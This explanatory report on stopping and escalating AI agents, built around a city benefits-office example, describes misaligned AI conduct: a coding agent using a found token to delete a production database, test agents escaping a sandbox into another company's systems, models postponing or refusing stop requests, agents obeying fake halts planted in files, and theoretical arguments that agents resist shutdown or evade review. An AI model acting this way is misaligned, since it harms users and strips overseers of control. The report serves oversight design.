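An agent can hand parts of its task to sub-agents, and a command that stops the agent may not reach them. In OpenClaw, typing "/stop" in the chat halts the session's work, clears its task queue and cancels its active sub-agents. An ordinary abort request from another program leaves the sub-agents working if it doesn't name a particular run. The tool reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, so an overseer does not see "stopped" while something is still running.

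A stopped sub-agent may also restart. Cloudflare's *Sub agents* describes a forced stop that immediately ends the sub-agent's running process but keeps the sub-agent's stored data. The sub-agent restarts the next time something calls it, so the overseer has to prevent further calls to keep it stopped.

For the payments agent, the choices look roughly like this:

| Scope | What the duty officer halts | What can carry on |
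|---|---|---|
| Current action | One cancellation | The agent moves on to the next claim |
| One agent | One running payments agent | Its sub-agents and any queued jobs |
| Agent and sub-agents | The whole group and its queue | Requests already at the bank |
| Credentials | The agent's access to the bank | The agent, which may look for another way in |
| Fleet | Every copy of the agent | Requests already at the bank, while harmless payments stop too |

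Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Halting the system at a lower level does not always stop it more completely. If the vendor shuts down the model's servers, the program may still carry out requests that the model has already made. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs, and it does not bring back a letter or payment that has already been sent. For the city, the interface to the bank is probably the best place to start, because requests turn into payments there and the finance department can close it without the vendor's help.

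An organisation affected by an agent's actions can also stop it. In July 2026 several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Similarly, a bank could hold suspicious transfers before anyone at the city notices a problem.

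### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice and divides it into four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are what someone can stop, how quickly and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" covers who may stop what. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies a stop, and "epistemic standing" is about whose knowledge counts. Yue had the authority, the evidence and the knowledge, but no stop that worked from her phone.

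An escalator is among the simplest machines to stop, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. Yet in February 2026, when an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later. Trained pilots are explicitly required to break off every unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

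Letting more people stop a system helps only if a mistaken stop does little harm. At a refinery, an abrupt shutdown can cause the gas release it was meant to prevent, so US law assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The city could divide authority in a similar way. Any caseworker could pause a single cancellation, since a mistaken pause would do little harm, but only the duty officer could halt all transfers. This division is harder to arrange when the caseworker and the agent belong to different departments.

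### How much happens before the stop takes effect

The damage before a stop depends on how fast the agent works and on three delays:

Harmful actions = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until a person or a monitor notices. Decision time then runs until someone orders the stop, and propagation time until the order has reached everything that must halt. Suppose the payments agent makes two wrong payments a second. The monitor takes 60 seconds to raise an alert, the duty officer takes 120 seconds to check it, and the order takes 20 seconds to reach every copy of the agent:

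2 × (60 + 120 + 20) = 400 payments

This system would pass a test that requires transfers to halt within 30 seconds of the order. But only 40 of the 400 payments go out while the order propagates, and 240 go out while the officer decides. If the monitor paused payments automatically and the officer checked afterwards, the total would fall to 160, but every false alarm would make rent late. A cap of one payment every five seconds would reduce the total to 40 without anyone reacting faster, but it would also slow correct payments.

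An agent can still have access after a stop because many services accept its token, a temporary digital key, until the token expires, and don't check whether its owner has withdrawn it. If a token stays valid for 15 more minutes and an overlooked copy of the agent keeps making two payments per second, that copy can make 2 × 900 = 1,800 more payments, bringing the total to 2,200. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this number, but the agent then depends on a renewal service that can fail.

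Another option is to delay the final effect of each action, as Perez proposes for actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. If the bank holds every payment for five minutes and the stop also freezes payments on hold, the city can recover all 400. With a two-minute hold, it would recover only the latest 240.

The formula assumes that the agent acts at a steady rate and that each action does about the same harm. It is of little use when an agent does all its damage in a single request.

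### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its main database on 24 April 2026 when a coding agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, and deleted the volume to try to fix a problem with its credentials. Aquino (2026) interviewed PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

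The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every kind of operation, including deletion, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups. The incident lasted nine seconds. Crane was watching but understood what had happened only after receiving texts that systems were going down.

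Any stop that waits for a person would have been too slow. Crane had also put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. The incident also shows that a credential stop can fail, because withdrawing one token does not stop an agent that can find another. Before relying on such a stop, the city would have to search its files for forgotten tokens and limit what each one can do.

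PocketOS at first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the lost data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway also introduced a delay before deletions. That delay will probably help future customers more than a faster stop button would.

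### Half-finished work and the safe state

A stop often interrupts an agent partway through a task. Suppose the payments agent cancels a claimant's rent payment in three steps. It marks the payment as cancelled in the city's records, tells the bank to withdraw it, and sends the claimant a letter. If the stop comes after the first step, the records show a cancellation but the money still goes out. If it comes after the second, the claimant receives neither the money nor an explanation.

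Engineers of industrial machinery distinguish between an immediate stop, which cuts the power, and a controlled stop, in which the machine winds down before it loses power. An AI agent needs both. An immediate stop suits an agent that is deleting data, even if it leaves a mess. An agent that misreads payslips can usually finish or reverse the claim it is working on before it stops.

A controlled stop depends on checkpoints, which are copies of a task's state saved when all the records agree. The payments agent would save a checkpoint before the first step and then log each step as it finishes, so that staff can see how far the agent got.

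Rollback returns the records to their state at the checkpoint. It works for data the city controls, such as the status of the claim, but it cannot reach the bank's systems or the cleaner's letterbox. It should cover only the records the agent changed, because restoring the city's whole database to its state at noon would erase every correct change caseworkers had made since then.

For effects outside the city's own records, developers use a compensating transaction, a second action that cancels the first. If the agent has wrongly withdrawn a transfer, the compensating transaction is a new transfer for the same amount. Both actions stay on record, and the new transfer may arrive after the landlord has charged a late fee. A compensating transaction can also fail, so developers need to write and test one for each type of action and decide what staff should do if it fails.

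If a stop comes after the program has sent a payment request but before the bank has replied, it is unclear whether there is a payment to reverse, and sending the request again could pay the claimant twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a claim record | Roll back to the checkpoint | Decisions that others based on the wrong record |
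| Cancel a transfer | Send a new transfer | Late rent and fees |
| Pay the wrong person | Ask for the money back | A loss, if they have spent it |
| Send a letter | Send a correction | Distress, or steps the reader has already taken |
| Delete data | Restore a separate backup | The loss of everything since that backup |
| Disclose a medical file | Impossible | The recipient's knowledge of it |

The city should concentrate its approvals and delays on actions that it cannot fully reverse. It also has to choose a safe state. Halting every transfer would leave thousands of other tenants without rent money. A better safe state might block new cancellations, let a basic scheduled program send the payments that caseworkers have already approved, and leave the rest to staff. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of essential service during an AI-related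 interruption.

Testers can check all this by stopping the agent at random moments while it works on copies of real claims, then comparing the city's records with a simulated bank's. Even if 50 independent trials produce no mismatch, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a mismatch.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

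A stop can also cut off far more than whoever orders it intends. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The two shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards, while a small group of partners used Mythos 5 to defend against cyberattacks.

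According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A stop can only be as selective as the information available when someone orders it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would mean collecting sensitive data from millions of people for an order that may never come. The city could prepare more easily by recording which version of the intake agent read each payslip. If one version is faulty, the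 duty officer can hold the claims whose payslips it read and let the rest go through.

The parties also disagreed about whether the evidence justified a stop. The government acted on a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Perez considers epistemic standing the central issue, because the dispute concerned who should make the final judgment about a model's safety.

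The restart happened in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

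The city could likewise correct the fault, rerun the affected claims and let the agent handle a small share of new ones before restoring it fully. The city's software must also distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe how version 2026.9.2 resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but after a deliberate stop it could restart a harmful task. A deliberate stop should therefore leave a lock that survives restarts and that only an authorised person can remove.

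### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied real stops in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents using instructions Perez had fixed in advance. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of them. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

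Institutions initiated most of the 241 stops. Companies or other private bodies decided on 76, government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 systems were halted by their own technical cutoffs.

The 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because it includes harms that were over in an instant, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In addition, the database is less likely to include stops that quietly prevent harm.

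Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used, one was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, however, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Only six of these 30 were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles and robots, so this is weak evidence about agents in a benefits office.

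The coding adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez chose 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five.

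The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least certain part. Perez gives no agreement figure for it, and the coding rules counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Readers who think the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening for such content would reclassify many of the 506 cases as technical gaps. The finding that most recorded harms were not stopped partway is much more certain.

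### The stop button in the AI Act

Perez's survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI suggests that the law seldom supplies the authority that is often missing. It found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, a Californian transparency law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Thirteen of the 40 are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the proportion seven of 28. Several others are voluntary and so could not contain a binding duty. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation, and none of the 40 establishes who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

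As part of the provider's duty to design for human oversight, Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

The Act does not define a safe state or specify who within the deployer's organisation may order a halt, what evidence they need, what they must preserve and when they may restart the system. No public authority can use the stop button. A deployer that suspends a system must inform the provider and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

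Responsibility can also fall on the party less able to act. If the city substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk agent, the city becomes its provider under the Act. The vendor must still give reasonable technical access, but mainly so the city can show that the system complies. The city would need a contract that obliges the vendor to help stop the agent at any hour.

Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because the clause covers both benefits software and safety components in machines, and no single definition of a safe state would suit both. Perez recommends an interruption plan that is agreed before deployment and binds everyone whose cooperation a stop requires. The city's plan might let the duty officer halt all cancellations after one confirmed wrongful refusal, while approved rent payments continue. It might require the head of benefits to approve the restart, once the corrected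 agents have reprocessed the past month's claims and a caseworker has checked every refusal.

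## Whether AI agents obey an instruction to stop

A stop imposed from outside the model works whether or not the agent cooperates, but a controlled stop is easier if the agent obeys. For about a decade, researchers have used mathematics to study when an agent has a reason to obey, and more recently they have measured how often agents obey.

### Why a stop can get in the way of a task

Suppose the city's payments agent has 500 transfers to process and a stop request arrives after 200. If its developers trained it only to complete as many transfers as possible, it scores higher by ignoring the request, even if it has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to make the same point.

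The argument that an AI agent will resist shutdown assumes that its only goal is to finish the task. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on can serve one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict the agent's behaviour without knowing how it weighs them. Some leading models resisted shutdown in 2025 experiments, but clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance.

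### Safe interruptibility

Stops can also distort what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor boxes more important.

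The city could introduce a similar bias by retraining the payments agent on the agent's own results. If duty officers often pause large payments and each pause counts as a failure, the agent may learn to split payments into amounts too small to attract attention.

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias, so that it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. This depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both add the latest reward to an estimate of what will follow:

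Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced halt is worth 0. Q-learning uses the 1 to update its estimate of going outside, even if a person halts the robot, because carrying the box was still the best option. Sarsa uses the 0, so every interruption lowers its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by having the update after an interruption use an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

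The proof for these methods assumes unlimited training in a finite environment where the agent keeps trying every action. To allow that exploration, some stop orders must have no effect during training, although the chance that an order works rises towards certainty. A duty officer could hardly accept stop orders that sometimes fail when real payments are involved. The proof also assumes that the designers specified the right reward.

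Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether developers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly and include much of the reinforcement learning applied to today's language models. Scheduled stops may also need a different solution, because an agent that knows it will halt at 2 am should prepare its work for the break. Most importantly, the interruption in this model overrides the agent. The theorem concerns what an agent learns from stops that work, so it does not establish whether an agent that reads a stop request will comply.

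### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The agent in their game tries to do what is best for that person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

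Acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Deferring to a perfect human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the value becomes:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

If *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43, this is better than switching off. Above that, the agent should switch itself off, which does little harm here.

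A more confident agent is a bigger worry because it takes less human error to make bypassing the person worthwhile. If the same action is good with probability 0.95, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the agent does better by bypassing the person once *e* exceeds about 0.095. If the agent is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes bypassing the better choice. Sometimes bypassing is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But confidence can be misplaced. In the cleaner's case, the eligibility agent received a definite income figure of €3,900 and no sign that the figure was wrong.

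Designers therefore need to represent an agent's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. The exact thresholds depend on how people err. The fixed error rate above is a simplification, and the original paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

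The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An agent with access to the city's files has many such sources. Today's language models are not built to calculate these values before each action, so the game is more useful for identifying bad incentives than for predicting what a particular model will do.

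### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. An agent that does nothing useful could easily meet the first two requirements. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that, under assumptions that look innocuous, useful agents will often try to prevent or cause the press.

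According to Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and may shut down early or late, having found between zero and five facts in either case. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer. If its preferences are also complete and consistent, it can be neutral between the early and late outcomes in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

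The third theorem links an agent's patience to how much it would give up to avoid a shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to find 101 in the next step would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown before that step. Long tasks require patience, so the agents most useful for them may also give up the most to avoid being stopped.

Developers could train an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. The agent might learn not to block the button physically, yet still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Its aversion to interfering might also be too weak if it met an opportunity much larger than any in training.

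Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes may comply even if it would otherwise have continued. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would resist being stopped even when continuing would cause a global catastrophe, whereas a benefits office has to worry about much smaller failures.

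They also differ over the remedy. One approach that builds on Thornley's work is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad argues that this sacrifices too much, because such an agent passes up gains it could make only by running longer. Whether the training is worth those lost gains depends on how often agents resist clear requests to stop.

### Seven models and 63,000 stop requests

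In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested whether models obey a request to stop. They cut off a recording of work at a chosen point, added the request and gave the result to a model as if it were in the middle of the task. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). They planned 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording.

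The six requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the text budget was nearly used up. Each carried a digital signature made with the operator's private key. The agent's instructions included the key's fingerprint, and the agent could ask a separate program, the controller, to check the signature. It could also stop, postpone or refuse without checking.

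An agent failed to comply if it postponed, refused or issued more commands for the task. This happened in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives the percentages for each model, along with two further experiments that had no signature checking:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no checking | Terminal-Bench, no checking | Fake stops obeyed, of 32 |
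|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 | 1 |

A model's rate of non-compliance can vary widely even within one setting. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 2.3% of stop instructions for task cancellations but 27.5% of those for production incidents. Its overall failure rate there fell from 21.6% near the start of a recording to 2.9% near the end, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

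The main figures also leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or badly formatted ones. An overseer would count those as failures too. With these replies included, the agents failed to register a stop in 3.2% of tests on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat.

Some agents carried on after the controller had confirmed the signature. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. However, on SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant replies that the researchers could classify accepted the order but used the command for postponing, so those agents may have picked the wrong command rather than deliberately refused.

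Agents most often explained their non-compliance on Terminal-Bench by saying that the request looked suspicious, which they did in 38.6% of non-compliant replies. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in about half of non-compliant replies. Kimi treated one budget warning as a deadline and wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

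### Requests without signatures and fake requests

Non-compliance was much higher when the same requests arrived as plain text with no way to check them. It reached 47.5% for Qwen on Terminal-Bench and rose from zero to 23.0% for Fable 5. But in these plain-text runs, any reply without a stop counted as non-compliance, which exaggerates the difference. With that stricter rule applied to both conditions, the average failure rate roughly doubled when requests could not be checked, from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek was an exception, failing to stop in 28.5% of Terminal-Bench runs with the signature system and only 6.7% without it, perhaps because the system required a more exact reply format.

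Obeying every request to stop is also dangerous. Biyani and colleagues hid a fake emergency halt in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Gemini obeyed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Grok in 15. Qwen never obeyed it, but Qwen also ignored genuine requests on these tasks more often than any other model. These counts are rough because there were only 32 attempts per model, 20 of them in code files. In the benefits office, an applicant or a prankster could put a fake halt in an uploaded document and stop the agent that reads it, which would delay other people's rent.

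Signatures should help separate genuine requests from fake ones, but the study does not show how well. The researchers planted fake requests only in runs without signature checking, and they report no results for forged signatures.

### Building and testing a stop request

The city should sign its stop requests. In Biyani and colleagues' system, the signature covers the full text, the task's identifier and the time of issue, so nobody can copy a valid stop from one task and use it on another. Their agents could decide whether to check the signature and what to do afterwards, which suits an experiment on obedience. In the benefits office, the ordinary software that runs the agent should verify the signature and then block new tool calls. The model can still receive the request, so that it can describe its unfinished work or help reverse it.

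An outside stop is still needed as a backup even if agents rarely refuse to stop. Suppose the city sends a stop to 20 copies of an agent, and each has an independent 3.6% chance of carrying on. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or about 52%. At 0.8% it is still about 15%. Overseers should also watch for further tool calls as well as explicit refusals, because agents formally postponed or refused in only 17% of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. In most of the others, they just issued the next command.

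Before release, the city could run the same kind of test on its own recordings, for example by inserting several differently worded requests at different points in 50 past claims, including halfway through a cancellation. Good results on software tasks would not be enough, because Qwen's rate differed more than tenfold between two kinds of software work. Recordings of real work may also look less like a test to the model. In Biyani and colleagues' study, two other AI models rated the SWE-chat transcripts as less likely to be evaluations than transcripts from the two benchmarks.

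Replayed conversations cannot show whether a process actually stops, because the researchers blocked the agents' commands and an agent can agree to stop while the process keeps running. The mathematical model in *Human Control* (2023) likewise separates an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown of the system and all its sub-agents. The replayed agents also could not disable the stop mechanism or dissuade an operator from using it, either of which would violate Thornley's second requirement. They were pursuing only their immediate tasks, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training.

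The city therefore still needs its live trials with a simulated bank, and could also use them to test whether the agent obeys an instruction to stop. Testers could give the agent access to a dummy stop control, send it a signed stop request partway through a batch of payments, and check whether it touched the control and whether any sub-agent was still running.

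## Escalation and the decision to hand over to a person

Unlike a stop, which a person starts after noticing a problem, an escalation usually has to begin before anyone has noticed one. The agent or the software around it must therefore detect when a person should decide. In the cleaner's case, a caseworker would have to see the claim before the payments agent cancelled the transfer.

### From the trigger to the resumed task

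An escalation starts when a condition called a trigger is met, such as a sharp jump in a claimant's recorded income. The decision then passes from the agent to a person.

The software then pauses the task. A caseworker may take days to answer and the server may restart in the meantime, so the software cannot keep the task only in working memory. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system that controls agents in companies. When a tool call looks too risky, AgentRunner halts it and saves the task in a checkpoint as "pending approval". After a restart, it rebuilds the task from the checkpoint and continues waiting.

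The reviewer also needs evidence. For the cleaner's claim, this should include the proposed cancellation, the reason for the escalation, the payslip beside the figure the agent extracted, and last year's income. A caseworker who sees only "income €3,900, over limit, cancel?" cannot find the mistake. The evidence should also include what is wrong with any document the system flags as unreliable. VeriWeave Govern (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), a rule-based checkpoint for agents' actions, records whether a required document is missing, outdated, unsigned or contradicted by another.

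Routing sends the package to someone with the knowledge and authority to decide. A finance clerk could hold the transfer but not correct the wage, so this case should go to a benefits caseworker.

The reviewer's answer has to fit the question. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) let AI agents ask a user questions and always replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, compared with 65% of questions that offered an alternative and 33% of questions about timing. A caseworker's screen should therefore offer answers such as "monthly pay", "weekly pay" and "ask the claimant" as well as yes and no.

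Before the task resumes, the software should check that nothing important has changed. If the cleaner sent a newer payslip while the claim was waiting, the old approval should lapse. An approval should also cover one exact action, so the agent cannot change the amount afterwards.

### When nobody answers

If no one answers an escalation, the system can refuse the action, keep waiting or proceed. AgentRunner keeps waiting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode for running when there is no user to ask. In that mode, the software ends the run if it has blocked too many of the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

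Whether refusing is the cautious choice in a benefits office depends on the request. If the software refuses to cancel a benefit, the rent money keeps coming, but if it refuses a first application, the applicant gets nothing. A claim left waiting past the day the rent is due has in effect been refused. The city should set the default to whichever outcome would do less harm if it were wrong.

When a caseworker doesn't respond to an escalated case, letting the system proceed anyway is the riskiest default for any action that is hard to reverse. Unanswered cases pile up when caseworkers are overloaded, so the system would make more decisions without review just when staff had less time to supervise it. Extending an existing payment for a month without an answer might still be reasonable, since the city can correct the amount later.

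The time limit should follow from the real deadline. If the bank needs two days and rent is due on the first, the caseworker might have three days to answer and a team leader one more before the default applies. Testers can check the time limits and the default by restarting the server while claims are waiting and leaving some unanswered.

### What different triggers miss

Action-based triggers escalate a decision when the action is irreversible, costly or outside the agent's authority. Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts, is one example. It lets the agent read and search files freely, and edit files inside the project folder because the user can undo those edits. A separate AI classifier checks every other action against more than 20 rules, including rules against destroying data, weakening security and using credentials the agent happened to find. When the classifier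 blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to the user.

In Anthropic's own test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses staff examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

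Rules that assess each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that software must keep track of an agent's earlier actions. For instance, an agent that has read confidential files might lose permission to send messages outside the organisation. Tallam has tested only the core of this design, without a live agent.

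A risk score can leave out the harm to the person affected. AgentRunner's score, which decides how thoroughly the system reviews a task, depends on the type of operation, the number of records, whether the task crosses organisational boundaries and how often similar tasks have failed. Cancelling one person's rent across two departments would score roughly 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.36 out of 1, if such tasks rarely fail. The tenant could lose their home, but the score is well below the 0.60 threshold for the fullest review. A separate check can still require human approval. The only results for AgentRunner come from Pan and Hou, who run it on a commercial platform.

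Triggers based on uncertainty escalate a case only when the agent is uncertain, and the eligibility agent had no reason to be. Anomaly triggers can catch a mistake made with high confidence if the case looks unusual compared with earlier ones.

| Trigger | Possible rule for the city | The cleaner's case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A caseworker approves every cancellation | Caught | Harm that builds up from permitted steps |
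| Uncertainty | Escalate below 99% confidence | Caught only if the intake agent doubts the pay period | Confident mistakes |
| Anomaly | Escalate if income has more than doubled | Caught | Mistakes in first claims, or so common that they look normal |

The city could use all three, but each would also send correct decisions to caseworkers. Whether an extra review is worthwhile depends on its cost.

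### Chow's rule for when to escalate

The basic rule for handing over a case comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best policy for a system that may reject a case instead of classifying it.

Suppose the software is right with probability *p*, a wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and a review costs *c*. An automatic decision then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. If reviewers never err, a review costs just *c*, so the city should escalate when:

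(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If an error costs €500 and a review costs €5, the confidence threshold is 1 − 5/500 = 99%. A claim at 98% confidence has an expected loss of €10, so a €5 review is worthwhile.

The cost of review can differ between cases, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a claim with a handwritten letter costs €20 to review, its threshold is 96%. The loss from a wrong decision can differ too. If a wrong refusal costs €500 and a wrong approval €100, the city should escalate refusals below 99% confidence but approvals only below 95%.

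Real reviewers miss things. If they catch a share *r* of the errors they see, a review prevents an expected loss of only *r* × (1 − *p*) × *L*, and the threshold becomes:

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*r* × *L*)

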